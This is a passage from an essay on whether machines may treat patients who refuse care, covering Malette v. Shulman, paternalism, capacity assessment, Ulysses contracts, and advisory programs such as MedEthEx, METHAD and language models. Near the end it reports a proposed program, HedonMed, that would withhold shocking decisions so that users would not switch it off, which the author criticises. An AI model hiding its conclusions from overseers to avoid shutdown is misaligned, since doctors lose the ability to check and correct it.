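The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed Shulman's appeal in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). Justice Robins reasoned that the emergency exception rests on the assumption that the patient, as a reasonable person, would want help. A doctor who knows that she has refused can no longer assume this, so the exception gives him no authority to treat her. Shulman's lawyer argued that a refusal counts only if a doctor has had the chance to explain its risks. Robins answered that Malette had written her instructions specifically for situations in which nobody could explain anything to her, so the lack of an explanation did not invalidate them. He accepted that the state has an interest in preserving life and in protecting the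 integrity of the medical profession. But he held that a patient's interest in directing her own life outweighs both, because a right to refuse would be meaningless if a doctor's conscientious judgement could override it.

Malette believed that accepting blood would deprive her of resurrection and eternal life, so by her own values the transfusion was a greater loss than death. A doctor who considers only the years of life he can save replaces her values with his. This is true even if he argues that keeping her alive respects her autonomy because death would end all her choices.

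Robins did not rule on patients who are terminally ill or who want to die. He also said that Shulman could have treated Malette like any other emergency patient if there had been real evidence that the card did not express her wishes. People who carry such cards accept the risk that comes with the right to refuse treatment. If a doctor obeys the card and the patient dies, her family cannot claim that she didn't mean it.

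### What a machine would have to find, read and believe

To learn that Malette refused blood, a machine would have had to find the card in her purse. Shulman was liable because he knew about the card, but a doctor with no reason to suspect a refusal could have given the blood lawfully. Unless regulators require a search, a manufacturer could therefore benefit from building a machine that doesn't look for refusals.

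The machine would then have to read the card correctly. A program that looked only for English phrases would have missed the refusal. One that reduced the card to "refuses treatment" would have withheld the salt solution she was willing to accept, and she might have died as a result.

Deciding whether to believe the card is harder. Robins accepted it because it was clearly Malette's, it was unambiguous, it concerned one well-known procedure, and no evidence contradicted it. Shulman's doubts were mere possibilities, which a program that works with probabilities could easily weigh too heavily. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 15 per cent of people who carry these cards accept blood when they are awake and facing death. A program that maximises expected benefit might treat this as a reason to transfuse every card carrier. Robins's rule would not allow it, because a statistic about card carriers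 is not evidence that Malette had changed her mind. A statement from her daughter that Malette had left the church the month before would have been evidence.

Malette's card would not bind doctors in England and Wales. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment is binding only if it is in writing, signed and witnessed, and states that it applies even if life is at risk. Her card had no witness, though doctors would still have to take it into account when deciding what was in her best interests. A machine could check for a witness's signature more easily than it could judge sincerity. But it would also have to establish whether the patient had since withdrawn the refusal or acted in a way clearly inconsistent with it, which it could not do from the card alone.

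### Soft and hard paternalism

Shulman had two reasons for overriding the card, and philosophers treat them very differently. He suspected that the refusal might not be Malette's own, and intervening for that reason is soft paternalism. He also thought he had a duty to give her the blood because she needed it. Overriding a person's own choice because it is bad for her is hard paternalism.

John Stuart Mill rejected hard paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Among his reasons were that people know their own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone who interferes, and that they develop their character and judgement by choosing for themselves, even when they choose badly. But he thought an officer may seize a man who is about to step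 onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If the bridge is only risky and the man knows it, the officer should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think.

Joel Feinberg built a fuller theory on that exception in *Harm to Self* (1986). He would permit interference when a dangerous choice is substantially non-voluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. The greater and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. If the choice is voluntary enough, he thought the person is sovereign over her own life, much as a nation is over its territory, which a neighbouring state may not invade merely because it would govern better.

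Sarah Conly defends coercion in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She relies on psychological research showing that people misjudge risks, overvalue the present and fail to learn from their mistakes, and therefore often defeat their own aims. She thinks the state should stop them when doing so serves ends they already have, works, and does more good than harm at a reasonable cost. Her best-known example is a cigarette ban, which she argues would help most smokers live the long and healthy lives they want.

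Conly writes mainly about laws for whole populations, and her argument does not easily extend to forced surgery. Being held down and cut open is far worse for a person than being unable to buy cigarettes. The argument would not have helped Shulman either, because Malette's refusal was a sensible means to her own end, salvation.

Better prediction is a stronger reason for talking to patients than for overriding them. A machine that predicts outcomes well would weaken Mill's claim that people are the best judges of their own good, but not his point about the value of choosing or Feinberg's argument from sovereignty. It would most help Conly, who needs to show that interference serves the patient's own ends. Suppose a man refuses to let surgeons remove a gangrenous foot because he thinks he will never walk again, and a program with a good record puts his chance of walking within a year at 90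 per cent. His refusal seems to defeat his own aim. But he is awake, so someone can show him the forecast. If he believes it and agrees to the surgery, nobody has to force him. If he understands it and still refuses, he may care about something the forecast leaves out.

Even if a machine could correctly predict a patient's later gratitude, the case of Dax Cowart suggests that this would not justify overriding his refusal. A gas explosion in Texas in 1973 burned most of Cowart's body, and doctors treated him for more than a year although he repeatedly asked them to stop. He later became a lawyer, married and said that he was happy to be alive, but he continued to insist that his doctors had been wrong to treat him.

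### Judging capacity

If hard paternalism is ruled out, whether a machine may override a refusal depends almost entirely on whether the patient has capacity, meaning roughly that he can understand, weigh and communicate this decision. MedEthEx, an early program that advised when to challenge a patient's refusal, needed a human to judge how autonomous the refusal was, but a machine acting alone would have to assess that itself.

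Even doctors find it difficult to assess whether a patient has the capacity to make a decision. MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity*, point out that there is no gold standard for checking an assessment, and that doctors' own values influence the result. Doctors also request assessments disproportionately often for patients from marginalised groups. Many use a sliding scale that demands more of the patient when the stakes are higher, so someone who refuses a life-saving operation faces a stricter test than someone who agrees to it, who may not be tested at all.

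Appel (2026), in *Irrational People Have Rights Too*, objects to asking patients for rational reasons because some people have firm, long-standing preferences about their care but cannot explain them to a doctor's satisfaction. Appel would look at whether a choice fits the patient's known values or, if nobody knows those, whether her preferences are consistent. This test would protect a patient who can't explain her choice from a program that scores her arguments. But consistency is weak protection for someone whose delusion has lasted for years, so it can't be the whole test.

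No published study appears to have tested whether a language model or other program can assess a real patient's capacity to decide about a particular treatment, though three recent studies come close.

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave 44 invented cases about patient autonomy to five doctors and to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.1, all since superseded. Six of the cases concerned capacity and seven concerned refusal. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack is oriented but refuses all help from an ambulance crew, who must decide whether to take him to hospital. The models matched the doctors' majority answer in 22 to 27 of the 44 cases. Each answer was yes or no, so random guessing would be expected to match in 22. After the researchers reworked the prompts, the models matched in 38 to 40 cases, but they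 were tested on the same 44, so the improvement may not carry over to new cases.

Before the reworking, the three models agreed with one another far more than with the doctors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.73 with one another, while the best of them scored 0.32 with the doctors. This casts doubt on Iserson's suggestion that a second program could check the first.

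Newer models did better on a different task. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the cases of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred for a decision about guardianship. Specialists turned each file into a standard summary that left out the conclusion. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then chose among five legal outcomes, and the researchers compared their choices with those of a medical board. Gemini did best, agreeing with the board in 86.3 per cent of cases. A program that always chose full guardianship would have agreed in 65.8 per cent, which makes Gemini's score less impressive.

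The models were weakest on the 27 people the board had placed under Article 408, which lets someone request guardianship because of age, disability or illness. They got about 30 per cent of these cases right and mostly chose full guardianship in the others. Part of the failure is explained by the summaries, which did not record whether the person had made a request. Aydogan and colleagues also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. Reviewers flagged only 4 of the 702 outputs for recommending full guardianship without justification or neglecting milder options, so many of the wrong answers must have come with plausible explanations. In any case, guardianship covers a person's affairs in general, whereas doctors judge capacity one decision at a time.

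*Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 51,195 emergency patients aged 65 or over at a Boston hospital. The researchers wrote simple rules based on vital signs, urgency, how the patient arrived, and ChatGPT's reading of the main complaint. Each rule labels the patient as having or lacking capacity, or gives no label. A statistical procedure then estimates each rule's reliability from the pattern of labels, and a second model refines the result into a probability that the patient lacks capacity.

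To test the program, three clinicians reviewed 2,000 of the records and agreed on a definite answer for only 708. The researchers had held back 284 of these for testing. Among them, the program flagged 37 of the 134 patients who lacked capacity and wrongly flagged 7 of the 150 who had it. The researchers had set the threshold high so that the program would flag at most 15 per cent of patients. They meant a flag only to prompt a clinician to look again.

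Even these figures probably overstate how well the program performs. The test left out uncertain cases, where help would be most useful, and the clinicians based their answers partly on the same information that the program's rules use. None of that information shows how a patient reasons about a treatment. Arriving by ambulance, for example, may be associated with confusion, but it doesn't justify disregarding what a patient says.

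MacIntyre and colleagues see more promise in using AI to screen patients and to find out why someone is struggling. They note that poor communication is one of the most common reasons doctors find that patients lack capacity. If a program detected that a patient had not understood the word "sepsis" and explained it in her own language, it might restore her ability to decide.

### Comparing the two errors

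When a patient refuses treatment, a machine can err by treating someone who had the capacity to refuse or by failing to treat someone who lacked it. The table shows how these errors trade off for 1,000 patients who refuse urgent treatment, assuming that 100 of them lack capacity. The middle row applies the error rates from Sandlin and colleagues' test to a machine that overrides the refusal of every patient the program flags, which is not how they intended the program to be used.

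| Policy | Incapable patients abandoned | Capable patients treated by force |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every refusal | 100 | 0 |
| Override those the program flags | 72 | 42 |
| Override every refusal | 0 | 900 |

Compared with obeying every refusal, following the program rescues 28 people who could not decide and forces treatment on 42 who could. This is an improvement only if abandoning an incapable patient is at least one and a half times as bad as forcing treatment on a capable one. If 300 of the thousand lacked capacity, the program would rescue 83 and force treatment on 33 who had capacity, a much better ratio. The program's value therefore depends heavily on how common incapacity is among people who refuse, and a builder would have to measure that for the patients the machine will be used on.

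Abandoning a patient is often worse than treating him by mistake, because a patient treated by mistake is still alive and can object. This supports Feinberg's brief intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. When capacity is in real doubt and time is short, a rescuer should do the least that keeps the patient alive until someone can ask him properly. But even minimal treatment can be the harm a patient wants to avoid, as a single transfusion was for Malette. The errors would also fall unevenly, because a program trained on records of whose capacity doctors have doubted will tend to flag the same kinds of people.

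Suppose the cyclist is awake when he reaches the roadside post and tells the machine to keep away from him. Blood loss can confuse people, so his refusal could be a symptom. If he can say that he is bleeding internally and will probably die without the operation, and he still refuses to let a machine cut him open, the machine should obey him, even after he passes out. If he thinks he is at home and the machine is a burglar, he has not refused an operation. No one has shown that a program can judge the cases in between, so in those the machine should get a clinician to talk to him over the video link.

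If the link is down, the machine should presume that the patient has capacity and operate only if he shows clear signs that he doesn't, such as being unable to say where he is or what is wrong with him. Some confused people will die under this rule, but it is better than letting a machine with no proven ability to assess capacity cut open people who are telling it to stop. The machine should also ask him exactly what he is refusing, because he may accept fluids, as Malette did, or an operation by a human surgeon if one can get there.

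### Ulysses contracts

Some patients want doctors to ignore their later refusals. In a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, a patient consents in advance to treatment that she expects to refuse later. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him, however much he begs.

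These contracts are mainly for people with severe episodic mental illness. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that a person who knows that mania will almost certainly do her enormous damage may rationally prefer to let trusted others enforce treatment, even if it is traumatic. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, and the patient cannot revoke it during the kind of crisis she wrote it for. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. German law makes ordinary advance directives binding but does not explicitly provide for self-binding ones.

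Malette's card was easier to honour than a Ulysses contract because she never contradicted it. Under a Ulysses contract, a patient might consent to treatment in March and refuse it in June, and someone has to decide which decision to follow. If the patient has lost capacity by June, the March consent should usually prevail, and enforcing it is close to relying on ordinary advance consent. Enforcing it while the patient still has capacity overrides a refusal they are competent to make.

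The contracts are meant to start treatment early, before a manic patient has spent her savings or lost her job, but early in an episode she may still be able to decide for herself. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this as the main concern about them. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts that are meant to be enforced even when the patient is most likely still legally competent. Supporters can reply that keeping a promise to oneself is also a way of running one's own life. But Mill thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. A few weeks of treatment is far from slavery, but a capable person who can't change her mind about what happens to her body has lost something important, even if she agreed to this in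 advance.

There seems to be no published study of a machine enforcing a Ulysses contract. But suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has agreed in advance to a small pump under her skin that releases medication when a program predicts mania from her sleep, speech and spending. Nobody would have to hold her down, and she might not notice the dose. Some people would accept being medicated without noticing. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* mentions one author, Singh, who would readily make a directive allowing others to medicate him covertly.

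The pump's weakness is false alarms. If the program checks her once a day and wrongly predicts mania on 1 per cent of her healthy days, she will get three or four false alarms a year. If she relapses once every two years, that makes about seven false alarms for each real episode. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, participants worried that without human oversight such alarms would lead to blame and unnecessary restriction, and that a false warning of relapse might even trigger one. Those who expected an alarm to lead to a thoughtful conversation with someone they trusted were less concerned.

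A prediction of mania also does not establish that she lacks capacity, which is what would justify ignoring her refusal. So the pump should alert a clinician she named in the contract. It may deliver the drug over her objection only if the clinician talks to her and finds that she can no longer decide, and only within the limits that she set and the law allows.

Letting a machine continue despite a patient's resistance is easier to justify during a short procedure. Suppose a robot is removing a clot from the brain of a lightly sedated patient, who agreed beforehand that it should carry on if the sedative made her panic and say "stop". Pulling the catheter out halfway might injure her, her confusion should pass within minutes, and a clinician is there to check that she is confused, so the robot may continue. If she is lucid and has changed her mind, it should stop as soon as it safely can.

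## Programs that learn to weigh patient autonomy against benefit

A robot that stops when a lucid patient says "stop", but carries on when a confused one does, needs a rule for how much a refusal counts. Since 2006 researchers have built programs that learn such rules from ethicists' verdicts, in effect looking for the function f that Rudzicz and Saqur left open. The two main ones, MedEthEx and METHAD, remained prototypes and only gave advice. They are now mostly of historical interest because researchers have moved on to testing language models. But both are simple enough for an outsider to check how they weigh a refusal against a benefit, which is much harder with a language model.

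### MedEthEx

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe how they built MedEthEx for a single dilemma. A health worker recommends a treatment to a competent adult, and he turns it down. She can accept his decision as final, or she can try again to change his mind. The program works in four steps:

1. The user scores both options on three of Beauchamp and Childress's four duties, leaving out justice. For non-maleficence, −2 means that the option will probably allow severe harm that somebody could have prevented, and +2 means that it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence has a similar scale for improvements in the patient's quality of life. For patient autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not.
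2. The program subtracts one option's scores from the other's, which leaves three differences: N for non-maleficence, B for beneficence and A for autonomy.
3. During training, an ethicist says which option is right in each case. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that hold for every correct example and for no incorrect one.
4. Given a new case, the program checks whether the differences satisfy the rule it has learned.

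A decision counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands his situation well enough, is under no undue outside pressure, and is not controlled by something like pain, medication or an irrational fear.

The scales allow only 18 cases, because they have three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of these cases, plus four incorrect examples made by swapping the options. They took the verdicts from work by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their team.

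| What the patient refuses, and why | Accept (N, B, A) | Try again (N, B, A) | Right answer | Its lead over the other option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| A drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of untrue rumours | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
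| Safe surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently because he is depressed | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

The program learned that one option is better than the other if its lead satisfies at least one of these clauses:

- N ≥ −4 and B ≥ −4 and A ≥ 3
- N ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
- N ≥ 1 and B ≥ −4 and A ≥ −2
- N ≥ −4 and B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

No difference can be lower than −4, so the condition "≥ −4" is always met and the first clause depends on autonomy alone. In plain words, Anderson and colleagues say, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and there is "either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence".

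Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, give a case that was not used in training. A patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, and understands that he risks complications, though probably not severe ones. Accepting his refusal scores −1, −1, +2, and trying again to change his mind scores +1, +1, −1. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −2, −2, 3, which satisfies the first clause. Subtracting the other way gives 2, 2, −3, which satisfies none, so the doctor should accept the refusal. If the patient instead refuses because he wrongly thinks he is allergic to the drug, his decision is no longer fully autonomous, and a human has to lower the autonomy score for accepting from +2 to +1. This one-point change reverses the answer. The second subtraction now gives 2, 2, −2, which satisfies the third clause, so the doctor should talk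 to him again.

Anderson and colleagues used logical clauses because they thought that fixed weights could not capture how the duties relate. The training cases support this view. Let n, b and a be positive weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The religious refusal in the first row requires 3a to be greater than 4n + 4b, so n + b must be less than three quarters of a. The chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b to be greater than 2a, so n + b must be greater than a. No set of weights can satisfy both conditions. The ethicists treated a fully autonomous refusal as final and weighed the duties only when a refusal was less than fully autonomous.

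The program learned a rule from four cases that covers all 18, but this is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems. Nine of the 18 cases involve a fully autonomous refusal, and the rule's first clause settles all nine. The verdicts on the 14 cases outside the original four also come from the same small circle of ethicists, and nobody asked patients. Still, the rule is sensible and agrees with the usual view that a doctor may question a doubtful refusal but must obey a clear one.

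The rule doesn't cover treating the patient by force, which was never an option. The autonomy scale has room for force at −2, but Anderson and colleagues left that score out. If somebody put it back without retraining the program, the rule could contradict itself, because it would be applied outside the cases it was meant for. For example, when a patient's life is at stake, force might be given the same +2 for harm and +2 for benefit as trying again. Accepting would be better than force, because it leads by at least 3 on autonomy and the first clause applies. But force has a lead of 0, 0, −1 over trying again, which satisfies the second clause, so force is better than trying again. Trying again has a lead of 0, 0, 1 over force, which also satisfies the second clause, so trying again is better than force. Anderson and colleagues knew that the second clause was somewhat speculative and planned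 to correct such clauses as new cases came in. Until someone did that, it would be reckless to use a rule about persuading patients to decide when to operate on them.

### From MedEthEx to robots

The Andersons next applied the rule to a machine that acts. EthEl, a prototype care robot, decides when to remind an elderly patient to take her medicine and when to report a refusal to a supervisor instead of reminding her again. A reminder's scores change as time passes. Soon after a missed dose, a reminder does no good and slightly annoys her, so it scores 0, 0, −1. When the delay has become dangerous, a reminder scores +2, +2, −1, and the robot gives it.

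GenEth, a program the Andersons published in 2018, made the method more general. It builds its list of duties in a dialogue with ethicists, whereas MedEthEx started with a fixed list. They had described the idea in 2009. If two cases have identical scores but ethicists want different actions, the scores must have left out something that matters, and the ethicists have to add a duty or use a finer scale. Suppose ethicists approve of the machine at the roadside post operating when no surgeon can be reached, but disapprove when one is on the video link. If the harm, benefit and autonomy scores are the same in both cases, the program needs another feature that records whether a human is available.

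That is an improvement because it helps designers discover what they have forgotten, but it only works for cases that somebody thinks to present. Neither EthEl's reminders nor its reports to a supervisor involve physical contact with the patient, so the method has not been shown to work for anything like surgery.

### Replacing the duties with welfare

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock say that the Andersons chose the wrong moral theory. They argue that humans have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that machines have the same duties as humans. To satisfice is to settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. They consider an option good enough if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy.

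Lucas and Comstock imagine a future program called HedonMed. It would start from the same expert judgements as EthEl, but it would go on calculating welfare even when the result conflicted with a prima facie duty. If it ran short of time or information, it would follow everyday moral rules until it could finish the calculation. They borrow this two-level approach from the philosopher R. M. Hare.

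They have a point about experts. Anderson and colleagues themselves mention that medicine has only recently moved away from paternalism. If someone had trained MedEthEx on the verdicts of leading doctors in 1950, it would probably have learned to press patients much harder, and nothing in the method would have revealed the mistake. (Tae Wan Kim and John Hooker press a related objection, that facts about what ethicists believe cannot establish what is right.)

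Lucas and Comstock are less reliable on how EthEl works. They explain its choices by adding each option's three scores and picking the option with the higher total. In the Andersons' first training case, this method would score trying again at 3 and accepting at −2, so the program would keep pressing the religious patient whom the ethicists said to leave alone.

Anderson and colleagues had already built a program that adds up welfare, and had moved on from it. JEREMY, named after Jeremy Bentham, rates how pleasant an action would be for each person from −2 to 2, multiplies each rating by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 according to how likely that effect is, and adds up the results. If a woman would very likely hate a forced transfusion and three relatives would very likely be delighted by it, she contributes −1.6 and they contribute 4.8, so the total is 3.2 in favour of forcing the transfusion. Satisficing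 blocks this result, since the woman would be unhappy, but taken literally it also blocks most other things a doctor might do. If she dies without the transfusion, her relatives will be unhappy, so neither option is good enough.

The most important principle for treatment without consent is that HedonMed has respected a patient's autonomy whenever it has satisficed welfare. Lucas and Comstock say outright that it would violate autonomy in the rare cases where welfare required it. They argue that no informed, reasonable person would accept a loss of autonomy that was against her interests overall. That is plausible, but it does not follow that she would accept every loss of autonomy that served her interests.

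The principle does little harm in the cyclist's case, because he has expressed no wish and an operation that saved his life would raise his welfare. HedonMed would have an hour left and hardly any facts about him, so it would probably use its everyday rules anyway, much as a surgeon would.

The theory does worse with Dax Cowart, the burns patient. A program that had predicted his later happiness would have recommended treating him against his will, whatever he said afterwards. The theory also does badly with Ruth, because Lucas and Comstock value autonomy for the feeling of control that is part of a happy life, and a patient under anaesthetic has no such feeling to lose. If the robot removed the growth on her bowel and she never learned that anyone could have asked her first, her welfare might well go up. The theory therefore gives the least protection to the patients who most need it, those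 who can't notice what a machine is doing to them.

Lucas and Comstock could reply that, on their view, a right action must also be one that no informed, reasonable person could reject. Georgette Malette was reasonable by most standards and rejected the transfusion, so this condition would protect her if HedonMed applied it. But she would then have a veto that does not depend on her welfare, and a duty to respect that veto is very close to the duty they wanted to replace.

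They also expect HedonMed to withhold any decision so shocking that its users would switch it off. This might prevent some forced operations, but it would also stop doctors from finding out what the program had calculated, which they would need to know before trusting it with a patient.

### Acting only where ethicists agree

As a safeguard, the Andersons argue that we should probably not let machines act where ethicists disagree about the right behaviour, even if this rules out uses that some people would like. They accept that ethicists disagree about a good deal, but expect them to agree on more over time.

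The condition gives clear and sensible results in several situations. Ethicists broadly agree that a capable adult's informed refusal is final, so a machine must leave her alone. They broadly accept public defibrillators. Most would agree that Ruth's team should finish the gallbladder operation and wake her before anyone touches the growth.

The cyclist's case is harder. Ethicists agree that somebody should stop his bleeding, but they disagree about whether an unattended machine should cut him open to do it, as Sullins's dispute with Patuzzo and colleagues showed. So the condition seems to forbid the operation, at least for now.

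If the machine does nothing, the patient dies, and there is no consensus that this is the right outcome either. The condition assumes that doing nothing is safe when opinions differ. That is reasonable for a care robot that might nag somebody too much, but much less so for a machine whose owners have placed it at the roadside to save lives. A better condition would require ethicists to agree that a machine with this one's record is preferable to no help at all. Even that needs a threshold, and Anderson and Anderson do not say how many ethicists have to agree.

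### METHAD

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program intended to handle more than one dilemma. It advises on whether to carry out a medical intervention, and covers patients of any age, with or without capacity. The user answers about 20 questions. Some are about the treatment, including how much it might lengthen or improve the patient's life, what harm it might do, and how likely each effect is. Others are about the patient's wishes. The user rates the patient's capacity on four levels from "not capable" to "fully capable" and, if it is impaired, rates how well an advance directive fits the situation or how well a surrogate knows the patient. If nobody knows what the patient wants, METHAD is supposed to consider only benefit and harm.

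The program is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for something that a person can name. Some nodes hold facts about the case, others represent the principles, and one gives the recommendation. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Each connection has a weight, positive if the first node raises the second and negative if it lowers it. At every step, each node that receives connections adds up the values of the nodes feeding into it, multiplied by the weights, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. In the usual notation:

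xᵢ(t + 1) = f(Σⱼ wⱼᵢ xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is the value of node i at step t, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from node j to node i, and f is an S-shaped function, for example f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The program repeats this calculation until the values settle. The recommendation then lies between 0 (strongly against the intervention) and 1 (strongly in favour), and 0.5 or higher counts as approval.

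An example with invented weights shows how such a network can give a refusal too little weight. Suppose two nodes feed into the recommendation. "Medical benefit" has the value 0.9 and a weight of 4, and "the patient refuses" has the value 0.9 and a weight of −3. The total is 3.6 − 2.7 = 0.9, and f(0.9) is about 0.71, so the program recommends treating a patient who has said no. If the weight on refusal is −6 instead, the total is −1.8 and the recommendation falls to about 0.14.

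Meier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to set the weights. It starts with many random sets of weights, keeps the sets whose answers come closest to the ethicists', combines them, makes occasional random changes, and repeats. The ethicists' answers were for 69 cases from published casebooks. Where a book gave no solution, the team's ethicists judged what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. The team also added copies of cases with one value changed at a time, so that the program could learn which facts made a difference.

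At first METHAD did worst on competent patients who refused highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood. Its score for treating them against their will was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists'. If the ethicists' score was 0.1, for example, METHAD's was between 0.4 and 0.7, so it would sometimes have recommended force. In most of the training cases, patients wanted treatments with large benefits and small risks, and the training set contained too few patients who refused them. The error shrank after Meier and colleagues added more versions of cases in which autonomy was decisive.

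They then trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, in three different splits. It agreed with the ethicists in 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the test cases. The test results varied a lot by type of case:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
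| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

The program's performance on refusal cases went from worst to best, which is encouraging, but there were only 11 such cases and the team had adjusted the training data to address that weakness. With about 23 cases in each test, 75 per cent agreement means roughly six disagreements. That figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a program that always gave the more common answer would have been right.

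Meier and colleagues left justice out of their program because countries disagree about what a fair distribution of healthcare is. They think the program needs hundreds more cases, and they warn that it may miss facts that its questions don't cover. They do not intend anyone to use it unsupervised in the foreseeable future, although they think advisory programs might one day help in emergencies with more moral decisions than people can make in time. A companion paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), suggests using the program for informal guidance and teaching.

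None of METHAD's questions is about who or what would carry out the intervention. For the cyclist, whose wishes are unknown, it would compare the benefits and risks of surgery and probably recommend operating. Its advice could differ between a surgeon and an unattended machine only if the user entered different risks for the two. Ms A, who cared whether a robot or her surgeon did the work, could record a refusal but not her reason for it.

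### Early language models

ChatGPT appeared eight months after METHAD and could discuss a dilemma in ordinary language without a list of scores. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, compares the two. He discusses a test by Rahimzadeh and colleagues from 2023, in which a woman in labour needs a caesarean because of a complication and refuses it. According to Meier, ChatGPT's answer implied that it made no ethical difference whether her refusal endangered only herself or her baby as well. He thinks that overriding her may be defensible in the second case but not in the first, so he concludes that the chatbot, like METHAD before its repair, failed on competent refusal. (English law is stricter than Meier: a capable woman may refuse a caesarean even if her baby is likely to die.)

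Meier also thinks that chatbots' explanations may not give the actual reasons for their answers, whereas anyone can inspect METHAD's weights. For now, he would leave real decisions to humans.

The wording of a question can also determine whether an older model flags that consent is missing. Mugu and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 about Rachel, a nine-year-old who breaks her elbow at school and arrives at hospital with her teacher. She needs an operation, but not urgently. Asked whether the surgeon could go ahead, Gemini said yes, because surgery was in her best interest. After ChatGPT reworded the question, without changing the facts, to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", Gemini said no, because her parents had to agree. A machine beside an unconscious patient has nobody to ask it about consent, so it will check for consent only if its builders have programmed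 it to.

### How newer models weigh the principles

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, measured the weights behind such answers. They wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, had doctors edit and approve them, and gave them to 12 models and 25 American doctors. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. The researchers scored each option on four principles, according to whether it promotes the principle (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0), and subtracted one option's scores from the other's, much as MedEthEx does. They then found the four weights that best predicted each model's choices and converted them to shares that add up to 100 per cent.

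As a group, the doctors gave patient autonomy 43.7 per cent of the weight. Four models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave it only 6.1 to 12.8 per cent. The other eight models were no further from the doctors as a group than most individual doctors were.

Those four figures are a warning to anyone who wants to connect such a model to a surgical robot, but the method assumes one fixed set of weights for all cases, which the ethicists behind MedEthEx's training cases did not have. A model that always obeyed clear refusals but otherwise ignored autonomy might get a lower share than one that gave autonomy moderate weight everywhere and overrode some clear refusals. The ranking of the principles was also unstable, since only two of the 12 models kept the same order for all four principles when other doctors rescored the options. The comparison with the doctors was more stable, and three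 of the four outliers were still the furthest away.

The models' consistency is more troubling than their average. A typical model, when asked the same question ten times, gave the same answer at least nine times in 82 per cent of the dilemmas. By contrast, in 24 of the 50 cases neither option had the support of more than 70 per cent of the doctors. Chandak and colleagues chose the dilemmas to be divisive, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary medicine. In divisive cases, though, a patient can ask a second doctor and may well get a different answer. If every hospital ran the same model, a second hospital would probably give the same answer as the first. If agreement meant more than 70 per cent and doctors stood in for ethicists, the Andersons' condition would bar machines from about half of these decisions.

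Chandak and colleagues also tested whether models would decline to choose when the instructions allowed it. The models recommended one of the options in about 99 per cent of their answers. At least for models told that they are experienced doctors and given two options, this result goes against Meier's observation that many chatbots avoid taking a stance.

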